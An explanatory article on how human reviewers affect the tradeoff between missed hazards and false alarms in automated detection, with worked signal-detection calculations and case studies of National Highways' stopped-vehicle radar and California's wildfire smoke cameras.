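# Human review of automated hazard detection: missed hazards, false alarms and accountability in public agencies

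## How missed hazards and false alarms trade off, and what human review changes

Automated hazard detection uses sensors and software to look for dangerous conditions that people would otherwise have to watch for. Public agencies use it to find wildfire smoke, vehicles stopped in live traffic lanes, guns in schools, gunfire in city streets, overheated wheel bearings on freight trains, cracks in bridges, tornadoes and earthquakes. In many of these systems, the software raises an alert, meaning a report that a hazard may be present, and a person called a reviewer confirms or dismisses it before anyone responds. The reviewer may work for the agency or for the company that sold it the detector.

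A miss is a real hazard that the detector or the reviewer failed to report. A false alarm is an alert that the detector raised or the reviewer confirmed when there was no hazard. With a given detector, an agency can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Agencies add human review to lessen this tradeoff. How well it works depends heavily on how rare the hazard is and on whether the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the detector.

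### From sensor to response

For example, a camera might watch a hillside for smoke. It takes pictures at intervals, and software gives each one a score that tends to be higher when smoke is in view. The agency or the vendor has chosen a threshold, and any picture that scores above it becomes an alert on a reviewer's screen. The reviewer studies the picture, perhaps along with those from the minutes before it, and confirms or dismisses the alert. A dispatcher sends a crew only if the reviewer confirms it. Nobody reviews the pictures that score below the threshold.

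*The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined air traffic controllers who use software that warns of dangerous situations. Some controllers acted without regard to the alert, while others responded to it only after getting more information. A model with one alert and one yes-or-no answer can't represent either behavior, but it is still worth understanding because it supplies the error counts that agencies and vendors publish.

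### The error measures

Every scan (of a picture or a passing train, for example) ends in one of four ways. When a hazard is present, the detector either raises a true alert or misses the hazard. When no hazard is present, it either raises a false alert or correctly raises none.

Three rates summarise these outcomes, each with a different denominator. The detection rate is the share of real hazards that the detector finds. The false positive rate is the share of harmless scans that trigger an alert. The false discovery rate is the share of alerts that are false. Some agencies call this last rate the false detection rate or the false alarm ratio, names that are easily confused with the false positive rate.

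Suppose a detector examines 100,000 scans, of which 10 contain a hazard, a base rate of 0.01%. Its detection rate is 90%, so it finds 9 of the 10. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless scans. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 alerts, or 0.9%, are real, which puts the false discovery rate above 99%. A vendor could accurately advertise a 1% false positive rate for this detector while its users correctly complained that 99% of its alerts were false.

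So few of the alerts are real almost entirely because hazards are rare. If 1,000 of the 100,000 scans contained a hazard, the same detector would raise 900 true alerts and 990 false ones, so almost half its alerts would be real. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with few false alarms per mile will give mostly false warnings. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a more extreme case, a luggage scanner that the Federal Aviation Administration once considered. It would catch 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. One estimate was that it would raise 5 million false alarms for every real bomb, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags.

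Anyone with a log of alerts and a record of what responders found can calculate the false discovery rate. The detection rate is much harder to calculate because it requires a count of the hazards that produced no alert. That count depends on ground truth, an independent record of what happened. Swets and colleagues warn against using the output of the system under test to help establish ground truth, because the system would then be scored partly against itself. They also point out that checks tend to concentrate on positive cases. In medicine, a suspicious scan leads to surgery and a tissue sample, while a clear one is confirmed at best by years without symptoms. In metal inspection, reliably finding out which specimens had cracks requires cutting all of them up.

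### Moving the threshold

Detectors make both kinds of error because hazardous and safe cases can produce the same evidence. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with eye pressure as a test for glaucoma. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. With a threshold at 30, the test misses every diseased eye below 30 and flags every healthy eye above it. Lowering the threshold detects more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones.

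Signal detection theory describes the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms mathematically. It began with work on radar in the Second World War, and *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), by David Green and John Swets, gave psychologists the standard account. The theory separates a detector's ability to tell hazards from harmless scenes from its threshold, the amount of evidence required to raise an alert. People easily confuse the two, but better sensors or software improve only the detector's ability, while the threshold is a setting that someone chooses.

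A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. Both rates are near zero at a very strict threshold and near 100% at a very lenient one. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, whereas a better detector has a higher curve, with more hazards found at the same false positive rate. A single pair of rates can therefore mislead. Without the curve, nobody can tell whether a test that finds 80% of cancers with a 20% false positive rate and one that finds 95% with a 50% rate are different tests or the same test at two thresholds.

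The usual measure of how well a detector separates hazards from harmless scenes is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, a report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, reprint published values of 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 0.8 for eyewitness identification and 2.0 for prostate cancer tests. Values above 3.0 are rare. They calculate that with a d′ of 1.0, a false positive rate of 10% means missing about 60% of targets, and cutting the rate to 1% means missing about 90%. The detector in the worked example has a d′ of about 3.6, which is very good by these standards, but 99% of its alerts are still false.

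### What each error costs

Where on the curve an agency ought to sit depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that a hazard is present, given everything known so far. Responding wastes C_FA, the cost of a false alarm, whenever there turns out to be no hazard, so the expected waste is (1 − p) × C_FA. Doing nothing costs C_miss whenever there was one, an expected loss of p × C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, responding is the cheaper choice when

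p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) takes the rule in this form from the computer scientist Charles Elkan. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) gives an example in which a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. One would then accept four false alarms to avoid one miss, and the threshold for acting is a 20% probability of a hazard.

In the worked example, let a miss cost 99 times as much as a false alarm. The bar is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. An average raw alert has a 0.9% chance of being real and falls just short. Counting one false alarm as one unit of cost, an agency with no detector at all suffers ten misses, or 990 units. An agency that sends a crew to every alert suffers one miss and about 1,000 wasted trips, or 1,099. It would do better to switch the detector off. (It would do better still to raise the threshold, since alerts with the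 highest scores may clear the bar even when the average alert does not.)

Signal detection theory leads to the same answer. The best threshold is the point where the slope of the ROC curve equals the odds against a hazard multiplied by the ratio of the costs. Here the odds are 9,999 to 1 and the cost ratio is 1/99, so a score should trigger an alert only if a hazardous scan is at least 101 times as likely as a harmless one to produce it. The average alert in the example falls short of this because the system flags 90% of hazardous scans and 1% of harmless ones, a ratio of 90.

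Correct decisions also have costs. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study of software that detects an irregular heartbeat, gives the general form, which replaces C_FA with the extra cost of a false alarm over correctly doing nothing, and C_miss with the extra cost of a miss over correctly responding. If a crew that arrives promptly can prevent only half of the loss, the second replacement roughly doubles the threshold in the worked example, to 2%. Only the harm a response would have avoided counts, so missing a fire that a passer-by will report four minutes later counts for less than missing one that nobody will see until morning.

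A false alarm takes up the crew's time and can close a lane or stop a train. It can also lead responders to confront the wrong people, who may be frightened or injured, and it leaves staff somewhat less attentive to the next alert. These harms seldom fall on one party. In aircraft inspection, a missed crack endangers passengers, while a false one takes a plane out of service at the airline's expense. At a busy airport, one aircraft that circles after a wind-shear warning can strain controllers for hours. Swets and colleagues note that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate but no false positive rate, and that manufacturers were willing to comply. Pilots and controllers then had to deal with the resulting alarms.

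Thresholds also stay the same when the consequences of errors or the base rate change. Manufacturers of early HIV tests chose thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. Clinics then used the same thresholds to test people, where a false alarm tells someone healthy that they may have a fatal disease. They also used the same thresholds for groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000, although the best slope on the ROC curve would be about 3,000 at the lowest rate and nearly 1 at the highest. Many philosophers hold that moral values should influence how much evidence scientists demand, and Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory to show that the right amount also depends on the base rate.

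Officials rarely state how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has ever put a number on how many safe people a hospital may detain as dangerous to avoid releasing one who turns out violent. Some officials instead fix an error rate, for instance by tolerating no more than 1% false positives, and accept whatever misses result. Scurich and colleagues describe this as avoiding explicit consideration of the costs, which is fair, but the chosen rate still implies a ratio. An agency that sends a crew to every raw alert in the worked example is acting as though a miss were at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm, even if no one there has calculated that figure. Scurich and colleagues say that the trade-offs built into aviation security may not be acceptable to everyone they affect, which is a good reason for agencies to write the ratio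 down, even roughly.

The rule has limits. It needs a real probability, and a detector's score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90% chance of a hazard unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes. It also treats each decision separately. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes independent decisions from those that draw on a limited supply. An agency with two crews and five plausible alerts faces the second kind, so it has to rank the alerts because it can't send a crew to every one above the 1% threshold.

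### What a reviewer adds

A human reviewer acts as another detector, so signal detection theory applies to reviewers as well as to machines. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes overseers by their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell the system's errors from its correct outputs, and their response bias, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence. Response bias varies widely from person to person. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents. Their false positive rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

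Suppose a good reviewer in the worked example confirms 95% of true alerts and rejects 98% of false ones. About 8.6 of the 9 true alerts and about 20 of the 1,000 false ones remain, so 30% of confirmed alerts are real, far above the 1% threshold. The total cost drops from 1,099 units to about 164, before the reviewer's wages. Using the detector with review costs less than having no detector as long as reviewing one alert costs less than about four fifths as much as a wasted response.

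*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives formulas for two tests used in series. The combined detection rate is the product of the two separate rates, here 90% × 95%, or 85.5%. The combined share of harmless cases cleared is the first test's share plus whatever the second test clears from the remainder, here 99% + (1% × 98%), or 99.98%. Review therefore cuts false alarms by a factor of fifty, from 1% of harmless cases to 0.02%, but it also dismisses some real hazards unless the reviewer recognizes every one that was flagged.

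Even after two stages of checking, most positives may be false if the condition is rare enough. Swets and colleagues give the example of HIV screening among company employees, about 3 in 1,000 of whom carried the virus. An employee who tested positive on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test of the time had a 13% chance of being infected.

Not every alert needs a reviewer. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gave physicians two thresholds, one above which a test is worth doing and a higher one above which they should treat without testing. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to software, which decides cases with very low or very high scores automatically and sends the rest to people. The framework assumes that reviewers identify negative cases perfectly,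 so it is more useful for allocating reviewers' time than for estimating how many errors will remain.

### More alerts, fewer hazards found

An agency that has just missed a hazard will feel pressure to lower the threshold. Suppose doing so raises the detection rate from 90% to 99% and the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The detector now finds 9.9 of the 10 hazards on average, up from 9, and raises about 5,000 false alerts, up from about 1,000. The 5% figure is optimistic, because if the scores for hazards and non-hazards followed bell curves of equal width, raising detection to 99% would raise the false positive rate to 10%.

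If the reviewer stayed as accurate as before, they would confirm 9.4 hazards, more than with the less sensitive detector. But the reviewer now has five times as many alerts to check, nearly all of them false, and experiments suggest that a heavier workload and the rarity of real hazards can both reduce performance. *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model, where reviewers who are short of time examine each item less closely and pass more items unchecked. If the reviewer's hit rate falls to 80%, they confirm only 7.9 hazards, fewer than with the less sensitive detector.

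The table shows the cases, with a false alarm weighted at 1 and a miss at 99. Its figures exclude the reviewer's time and depend on the assumption that the reviewer continues to reject 98% of false alerts.

| Arrangement | Hazards acted on (of 10) | False alarms acted on | Share of responses that are justified | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | – | 990 |
| Strict threshold, no review | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1,099 |
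| Strict threshold, reviewer keeps 95% of true alerts | 8.6 | 20 | 30% | 164 |
| Lenient threshold, no review | 9.9 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 5,009 |
| Lenient threshold, reviewer keeps 95% | 9.4 | 100 | 9% | 159 |
| Lenient threshold, reviewer keeps 80% | 7.9 | 100 | 7% | 306 |

The lenient threshold finds more hazards than the strict one only if the reviewer keeps at least 86% of true alerts. It costs less overall only if the reviewer keeps about 94.5%, so a drop of half a percentage point from the original standard eliminates the saving.

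Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the general case, treating the machine and the person as two noisy channels that receive partly the same evidence. They found that the best threshold for the machine alone, which designers usually chose, is not the best for the pair. Setting the machine's threshold with the operator's workload in mind could greatly improve the pair's performance. A vendor that tunes its detector in the laboratory, without the people who will monitor it, is optimizing only the machine.

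### The hazards that never reach a reviewer

In the worked example at its strict setting, one of the ten hazards raises no alert. Reviewers cannot find it by checking alerts, however carefully, because it is among the roughly 98,991 scans that raised none. Somebody has to look through those scans to find it. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) make the same point about medical tests done in sequence. A false negative on a poor first test keeps the patient from ever having the good second one.

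A simulation of the US food-assistance programme SNAP suggests how much a separate search for errors can add to automated flagging. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares having human reviewers correct only the errors that software flags with doing this alongside ordinary review, which can also find errors in cases the software did not flag. When the software caught 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors using the flags alone, and 25 met it using both. When it caught all of them, the counts were 21 and 27. The combined approach still did better because the software could not detect some kinds of error at all. For physical hazards, emergency calls from the public and routine patrols can serve the same purpose as ordinary review, provided the agency keeps them going after it buys the detector.

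### When reviewer and detector make the same mistakes

Multiplying 90% by 95% is safe if the 95% was measured by watching the reviewer handle this detector's own alerts. Often it will come from elsewhere, such as a training exercise with ordinary pictures. Multiplying then means assuming that the reviewer and the detector err independently, so that a scene that fools the detector is no more likely than any other to fool the reviewer. Fanshawe and colleagues call this a strong assumption. It might fail because low cloud that the software mistakes for smoke may well look like smoke to a person too.

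When the detector and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, they miss fewer hazards but raise more false alarms than if their mistakes were independent. The detector flags the obvious hazards, which the reviewer also finds obvious, so fewer are dropped at review than multiplying the two detection rates would predict. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests agree more than chance would explain, the second does better on cases the first caught and worse on cases it missed. A reviewer who searches the unflagged scans for missed hazards should therefore expect to find fewer than a general test of skill would suggest.

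Review removes fewer false alarms when the reviewer and the detector mistake the same harmless scenes for hazards. The harmless scenes that trigger alerts are the ones that look most like hazards, so a reviewer who rejects 98% of ordinary harmless scenes may reject only 90% of these. In the worked example, that would leave 100 false alarms after review instead of the 20 expected from multiplying the error rates, and about 8% of confirmed alerts would be real instead of 30%.

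Face recognition allows a direct test of human review, because an alert means that an algorithm has matched two photographs and a person can check the match by eye. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) used pairs of different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had scored as alike. They sorted the pairs by the strictest threshold each would pass, from settings that let through one false match in a thousand to settings near one in a million. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged twelve pairs from a single algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person, without first seeing the algorithm's verdict. The volunteers caught some false matches, but fewer of those that had passed the stricter settings. Their success also varied with the algorithm, although all four algorithms were about equally accurate on their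 own.

The pairs were the hardest in each band, so the volunteers' scores are closer to a minimum than to an average, and trained staff might do better. Even so, raising the threshold leaves fewer but more convincing false alerts, so the reviewer's 98% will not stay at 98%. Two detectors with identical error rates can also leave different numbers of false alarms after review, and a buyer can find this out only by testing each detector with the people who will review its alerts.

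## Radar that detects stopped vehicles on English motorways

An all-lane-running motorway has an ordinary traffic lane in place of a hard shoulder, so a driver in trouble has to reach one of the emergency areas beside the road. A car that loses power before it gets there stops in a live lane, with traffic approaching from behind at motorway speed. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main A-roads, has installed roadside radar on these stretches to detect stopped vehicles.

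Safety work between 2010 and 2012 predicted a higher risk to vehicles stopped in running lanes outside peak hours, according to the *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022) by the Office of Rail and Road, the company's regulator. Trials of detection equipment on the M25 and M62 followed. In a letter to a coroner, Highways England (2021), as the company was then called, accepted that moving vehicles were more likely to hit stationary ones where there was no hard shoulder. It argued that other safety gains outweighed this risk and that the roads operated extremely safely even without the radar.

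*Nargis Begum*, a coroner's report (Mundy, 2022), describes a death on the M1 in September 2018, before the radar arrived, after a stopped car went undetected. The car lost power and came to rest partly in lane 1. Mrs Begum had got out and was resting against the barrier when, 16 minutes and 21 seconds after the car stopped, another car ran into it and pushed it into her. By then 153 drivers had passed, and none had reported it. One told the inquest that he and his passenger had discussed calling, but he didn't because he assumed that the motorway's cameras would detect the car. But National Highways' *BBC Panorama on smart motorway technology* explains that operators don't routinely watch the cameras for incidents and instead use them to check incidents that someone or something else has reported.

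### The sign comes on before anyone has looked

The radar units rotate four times a second, according to their manufacturer, Navtech. Software tracks each vehicle and compares its speed, and how long it has been still, with the traffic around it. When a vehicle stops in a live lane or an emergency area, the software alerts a regional control room. If the vehicle is in a live lane, the system also displays "report of obstruction" on two message signs upstream, without human approval. For its *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023), the Office of Rail and Road compared 1,719 alerts with the sign logs and found that 97.1% had changed a sign.

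The operator reviews an alert by turning a camera towards the location and classifying what it shows. If a vehicle is blocking a lane, the operator closes the lane with a red X on the overhead signals and sends a traffic officer. National Highways requires operators to start investigating 99% of alerts within 30 seconds and to classify 95% within 90 seconds. Traffic officers' average attendance time in December 2025 was 8 minutes 38 seconds, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026).

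Operators therefore decide whether to close a lane or send a patrol, but they do not review the first warning. They can clear the sign if they recognize a false alert, but some drivers will already have seen it. This division of work is reasonable because a needless message does little harm, while a needless lane closure disrupts traffic and can create risk. Many stops are also short. National Highways studied 1,089 of them and found that 76% lasted five minutes or less, according to the Office of Rail and Road's 2025 report, *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*. In most of those cases the vehicle would be gone before an officer arrived, so the automatic sign would provide much of its occupants' protection.

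Separate detectors measure traffic speed, and when they set a limit of 40 mph or below, the software suppresses stopped-vehicle alerts before they reach the operator. Otherwise, every queue would flood the control room with alerts. But a car that breaks down in slow traffic may then raise no alert, although the operator might notice that the speed limits have changed. Alan Hames, a retired road engineer, told the trade magazine Highways that the choice was between missing dangerous incidents with suppression on and overloading the system with false alarms with it off.

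Suppressing alerts also makes it harder to tell what the radar has detected. In a six-day trial on 13 km of the M25, whose results appeared in 2016, video showed 294 stops and the system sent the control room alerts for 192 of them, or 65%. Highways England scored the trial at 86.4% by counting another 62 stops as "allowable" misses. It later told the magazine Highways that the radar had detected 45 of the 62 but suppressed the alerts, and had not detected the other 17. Sixteen of those 17 were inside the trial area but out of the radar's range. Highways England wanted to exclude these 16 from the total, which would mean the radar had detected about 85% of the remaining stops, including those with suppressed alerts.

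### What the targets imply about costs

The radar must detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles and raise each alert within 20 seconds of the stop, and fewer than 15% of its alerts may be false. Suppose 100 vehicles stop and the radar performs exactly at the detection and false-alert limits. It misses 20 vehicles and, if each detected vehicle raises one alert, produces about 14 false alerts alongside 80 true ones. The specification therefore allows more misses than false alarms, which looks odd because a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm mostly puts an unnecessary message on a sign.

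Weighing the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a miss gives a rough sense of how odd the 15% target for false alerts is. Requiring each alert to be at least 85% likely to be real makes sense only if a false alarm is 5.7 times as harmful as a miss. The target is looser than that, because 15% is an average and the weakest alerts can be much less reliable. Still, nobody comparing the harm from one needless sign with the harm from one undetected car would choose a ratio near 5.7. By the same reasoning, a sign would be worth setting even if three quarters of alerts were false, as long as a miss was more than three times as harmful as a false alarm.

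The false-alert target makes more sense as a limit on workload. National Highways told the regulator that an effect it calls "mirroring" could generate hundreds of false alerts in a short time and overwhelm the operators. Such a burst does far more harm than the same number of false alerts spread over a week, because alerts about vehicles that really have stopped may be waiting in the same queue. Drivers who repeatedly see signs warning of obstructions that aren't there may also stop believing the signs.

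National Highways told the Office of Rail and Road that it had set the targets partly according to the technology available, and that a higher detection rate would have meant slower detection. Presumably the software can tell a stopped vehicle from a crawling one more reliably if it waits longer. The regulator asked whether a different balance, such as 90% detection with looser limits elsewhere, would have reduced the risk further. National Highways replied that it had considered this during the trials, but it provided no evidence of what it had concluded.

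### Checking the radar against recorded video

National Highways counts misses and false alarms by recording 24 hours of video at each site and reviewing it afterwards. A stopped vehicle that triggered no alert counts as a miss, unless it was standing in a queue. An alert that doesn't match a stopped vehicle on the video counts as a false alarm. The company repeats the test every year and the regulator publishes the results.

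| Year of test | Sites | Detection rate | False discovery rate | Average time to alert | Share of all stops detected within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 67.5% | 74.8% | 47.6 s | – |
| 2023 | 21 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 s | 82% |
| 2024 | 12 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 s | 78% |
| 2025 | 25 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 s | 75% |

The radar performed poorly in every region in 2022. Regional detection rates ranged from 59.6% to 79.6%, and between 63.8% and 83.5% of alerts were false. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, warned that so many false alerts could lead operators to miss real ones. From April to August 2022, operators classified fewer than 70% of alerts within 90 seconds, against the required 95%. Operators in the West Midlands control room told visiting staff from the regulator that the cameras on a new system were slow to pan, tilt and zoom, and that broken cameras took too long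 to repair. The regulator considered slow classification less critical than the radar's own failings, on the grounds that it did not directly affect the safety benefit.

National Highways then changed the software, partly to filter out repeated alerts from queuing traffic, and finished installing the new version in June 2023. In tests that year, the radar detected 89% of stopped vehicles, and 6% of its alerts were false. On a second visit to a control room, the regulator's staff saw far fewer false alerts than they had the year before.

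### The alerts left out of the 2023 results

The company had also changed how it scored the tests, leaving out alerts from outside the area the radar is meant to cover and alerts it called unverified, meaning that the video didn't show everything needed to score them. Of the 3,850 alerts at the 21 sites, 3,286 (85%) were unverified. Highways reported both the improvement and doubts about the data behind it.

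An alert could go unverified because the camera was facing the other way when the vehicle stopped, so nobody could time the detection. The camera might also have turned only in time to show a vehicle driving off, or an empty road. An empty road could mean a false alert or a stop that had already ended, and on the M20 more than half of verified stops lasted less than 135 seconds. National Highways kept only the cases it was certain about. That rule is fair for measuring delay, but it discards most of the evidence about false alarms, and the share of false alarms among the excluded alerts might have been much higher than 6%.

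The Office of Rail and Road asked National Highways to show that the software, and not the new scoring method, had produced the improvement. National Highways took data from before and after the software change at three pilot sites, on the M20, M1 and M6, and scored both sets with each method. Detection, delay and false alerts all improved under either method. This is good evidence that the software helped, but it doesn't show by how much, because the regulator did not print the figures, and the magazine Highways had to ask for them. It also doesn't show that the whole network would have met the targets under the old method, since the company didn't repeat the exercise at the other 18 sites.

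The 2023 report described the 564 cases left after the exclusions as alerts. A detection rate based only on alerts would leave out every missed vehicle. The 2025 report instead calls the cases stopped-vehicle events, which can include misses, and Highways noted the correction.

National Highways later reviewed some of the unverified cases. Among the stops it could assess, the radar had detected 78 of 84 (93%) at five sites in 2023 and 69 of 73 (95%) at twelve sites in 2024, compared with 86% of verified stops. The Office of Rail and Road took this as further reason for confidence in the results, but it is weaker evidence than the ordinary test, which counts stops that a camera happened to be watching from the start. Operators turn the cameras towards alerts, so a camera turned to a vehicle after it has stopped will tend to show one the radar has detected. The detection rate in these cases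 would therefore look high even if the radar were missing many vehicles elsewhere.

The recheck showed less about false alarms. Of the 1,352 unverified alerts in 2024, the company could match only 378 to a stop. Some of the other 974 were probably real stops that ended before a camera turned towards them, but nobody knows how many. In 2025, about two thirds of alerts at 19 of the sites (2,092 of 3,129) still went unverified. The detection rates are therefore more reliable than the false discovery rates.

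### Late alerts and small samples

In 2025 the cameras recorded 926 stops, and the radar detected 786 of them, or 85%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true national rate is between about 82% and 87%, a range entirely above the target. But the radar raised an alert within 20 seconds for only 88% of the vehicles it detected, or about 692. That is 75% of all the recorded stops, and the rest produced a late alert or none.

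Whether 75% is a failure depends on how one reads the specification. The regulator's first report defined the detection rate as the share of stops "correctly reported within the performance limits", and gave 20 seconds as a maximum. If the time limit is one of those limits, the system fell short of 80% in both 2024 and 2025. The headline results instead include late detections and compare the average delay with 20 seconds, which can hide some very late alerts. At one site on the M1, between junctions 32 and 35a, alerts for 77% of detected vehicles came in time, but the average delay was 47.5 seconds. The share detected in time has also fallen each year since 2023, although the company tested a different set of sites each time.

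Results for single sites are much less certain. On one part of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, the radar detected 22 of 29 stops, or 76%. With so few stops, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58%, a serious failure, to 88%, which is better than the national average. On the M6 between junctions 10a and 13, the radar detected all 22 stops in its test, but it could also have done so by luck if its true rate were 90%.

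Repeated tests at one site give better evidence than a single test. The same part of the M1 scored 76% in 2023 and 69% in 2024. The 2024 and 2025 tests together recorded 40 detections in 55 stops, or 73%, with a plausible range of 60% to 83%. This range just includes the target, but it makes the site unlikely to perform as well as the network as a whole. Some caution is needed, because the worst record among 25 sites will partly reflect bad luck. National Highways told the Office of Rail and Road that separate equipment faults had affected the 2023 and 2024 tests and that it had fixed them. After the 2025 result, it planned closer monitoring.

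The sample is also small for live lanes, where stops are most dangerous. Only 112 of the 564 stops scored in 2023 were in live lanes, and the rest were in emergency areas. The detection rate was 89% in both, but the true rate for live lanes could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 94%.

### How much better detection would reduce the risk

National Highways has modelled the risk to a vehicle stopped in a live lane, with and without the radar. If the radar met its performance targets, the modelled risk fell by 51.8%. In a second run, which assumed 85% detection and used data from early installations on the M3 and M20, it fell by 53.1%, only 1.3 percentage points more.

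If the radar does nothing for the vehicles it misses, a 51.8% reduction in risk at 80% detection means it removes about 65% of the risk for each vehicle it detects. Even a perfect detector would then leave about a third of the risk, from the seconds before the sign changes and from drivers who don't react to it. On this reasoning, raising detection from 80% to 85% should add about three points to the reduction, so the new data in the second run probably offset at least part of that gain. Later runs, based on the 2023 and 2024 test results, gave reductions of 60.5% and 57.8%.

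These figures are a reason to care about speed, working signs and drivers' behavior as well as misses. They all come from a model, though, and in 2023 the Office of Rail and Road said it was unclear how the company would validate the model's assumptions. In 2025 the message signs on these and other roads were available only about 91% of the time, against a target of 95%. A separate evaluation is assessing whether the company's wider safety program, which includes the radar, has made stops in live lanes rarer or shorter, but the regulator doesn't expect firm conclusions before 2028.

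### Public targets and what they leave out

National Highways sets its own targets and runs its own tests. The regulator publishes the results and presses the company about them. After the 2022 failures, the company committed to meeting the targets by the end of June 2023. When it reported success at the three pilot sites, the regulator's chief executive replied by letter that the results needed caution because they covered so few sites and the method had changed (Larkinson, 2023, *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways*). He also said that the regulator would require further rapid improvements if the network as a whole fell short. Since then the regulator has obtained figures for the share of alerts raised within 20 seconds and published results for each site, so outsiders can do the calculations above.

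A national average can hide sites where the radar performs poorly, and a driver who breaks down depends on the radar at that spot. After the 2023 tests, a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport* stated that "all schemes" now met the performance requirements. According to Highways, five of the 21 sites had detection rates below 80%, as did six of 25 in 2025.

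The annual test also measures only the radar's misses and false alarms, not the operators', so it can't show how often an operator dismisses a real stop or closes a lane unnecessarily. National Highways reports that by 2024 its operators were setting signs and signals within 90 seconds for 94% of live-lane stops. That is much better than the classification times of 2022, though the two measures aren't quite the same, and neither shows whether the operators' decisions were correct.

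An annual average cannot explain what happened to one particular car. On 29 June 2023, about two weeks after the software upgrade was complete, Kevin O'Reilly ran out of petrol in lane three of the M6 near junction 12, and a lorry hit his car. He died of his injuries the following February. The coroner's report, *Kevin O'Reilly* (Serrano, 2025), records that the inquest accepted that such motorways "were not monitored". That is true of the cameras, which nobody watches continuously, but not of the radar. The report doesn't mention the radar, so it is unclear from the report whether the radar raised an alert. The control room's logs should have shown this, but National Highways' *Regulation 29 Response to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025) states that the company was not an interested person at the inquest and that nobody had invited it to give evidence.

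## Cameras that look for wildfire smoke

The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, a network of wildfire cameras used mainly by CAL FIRE, the state's firefighting agency. A member of the fire service examines each alert before a crew leaves the station, unlike on English motorways, where the warning sign comes on before an operator has looked.

### From camera sweep to fire crew

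In 2023 CAL FIRE announced a trial of smoke-detection software in six of its regional units. The camera network then had 1,032 cameras, each of which turns a full circle about every two minutes and can see up to 60 miles on a clear day. The software checks each image for changes from the previous one, chiefly smoke, and marks any it finds with a red box and a percentage showing its degree of certainty. A trained officer in the emergency command center then looks at the camera feed, decides whether there is a fire and, if so, dispatches crews, according to Government Technology.

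CBS News' *Cal Fire scores successes using A.I. to spot wildfires* describes a fire detected during the trial. In the middle of a July night, a camera in the Cleveland National Forest stopped on an anomaly and zoomed in. Battalion chief Scott Slumpff confirmed that it was a fire and sent crews, who kept it to ten feet square. The local dispatch center hadn't known about it. Before the software, staff watched the feeds themselves, possibly hundreds at a time, and eye fatigue was a constant worry. All 21 of CAL FIRE's dispatch centers had the tool by September 2023, according to the California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*.

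The software now processes more than 7 million images a day, according to *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), an article published by Microsoft, which helps develop it. Fires are very rare among them. CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* credits the cameras with 3,600 fires, or about ten a day even if they all fell within one year. If the software wrongly flagged just one image in a thousand, it would raise 7,000 false alerts a day, more than 300 for each dispatch center. A usable system therefore needs a much lower error rate per image, or must combine several images before it alerts anyone. ALERTCalifornia's software compares views from different cameras to verify a location before it sends an alert.

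### Screening by the vendor

Pano AI, a San Francisco company, sells a camera service in which analysts check whatever the software flags and pass on only what they believe to be a fire. Pineda and Peterson (2026), in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*, put the price at around $50,000 per camera per year, including round-the-clock analysts. The customers are utilities, forestry companies and government agencies in 17 American states, Canada and Australia. In March 2026, the analysts ruled out cloud and dust before alerting Arizona's forest service and largest electric utility to smoke in the Coconino National Forest. Firefighters contained the fire before it grew past 7 acres.

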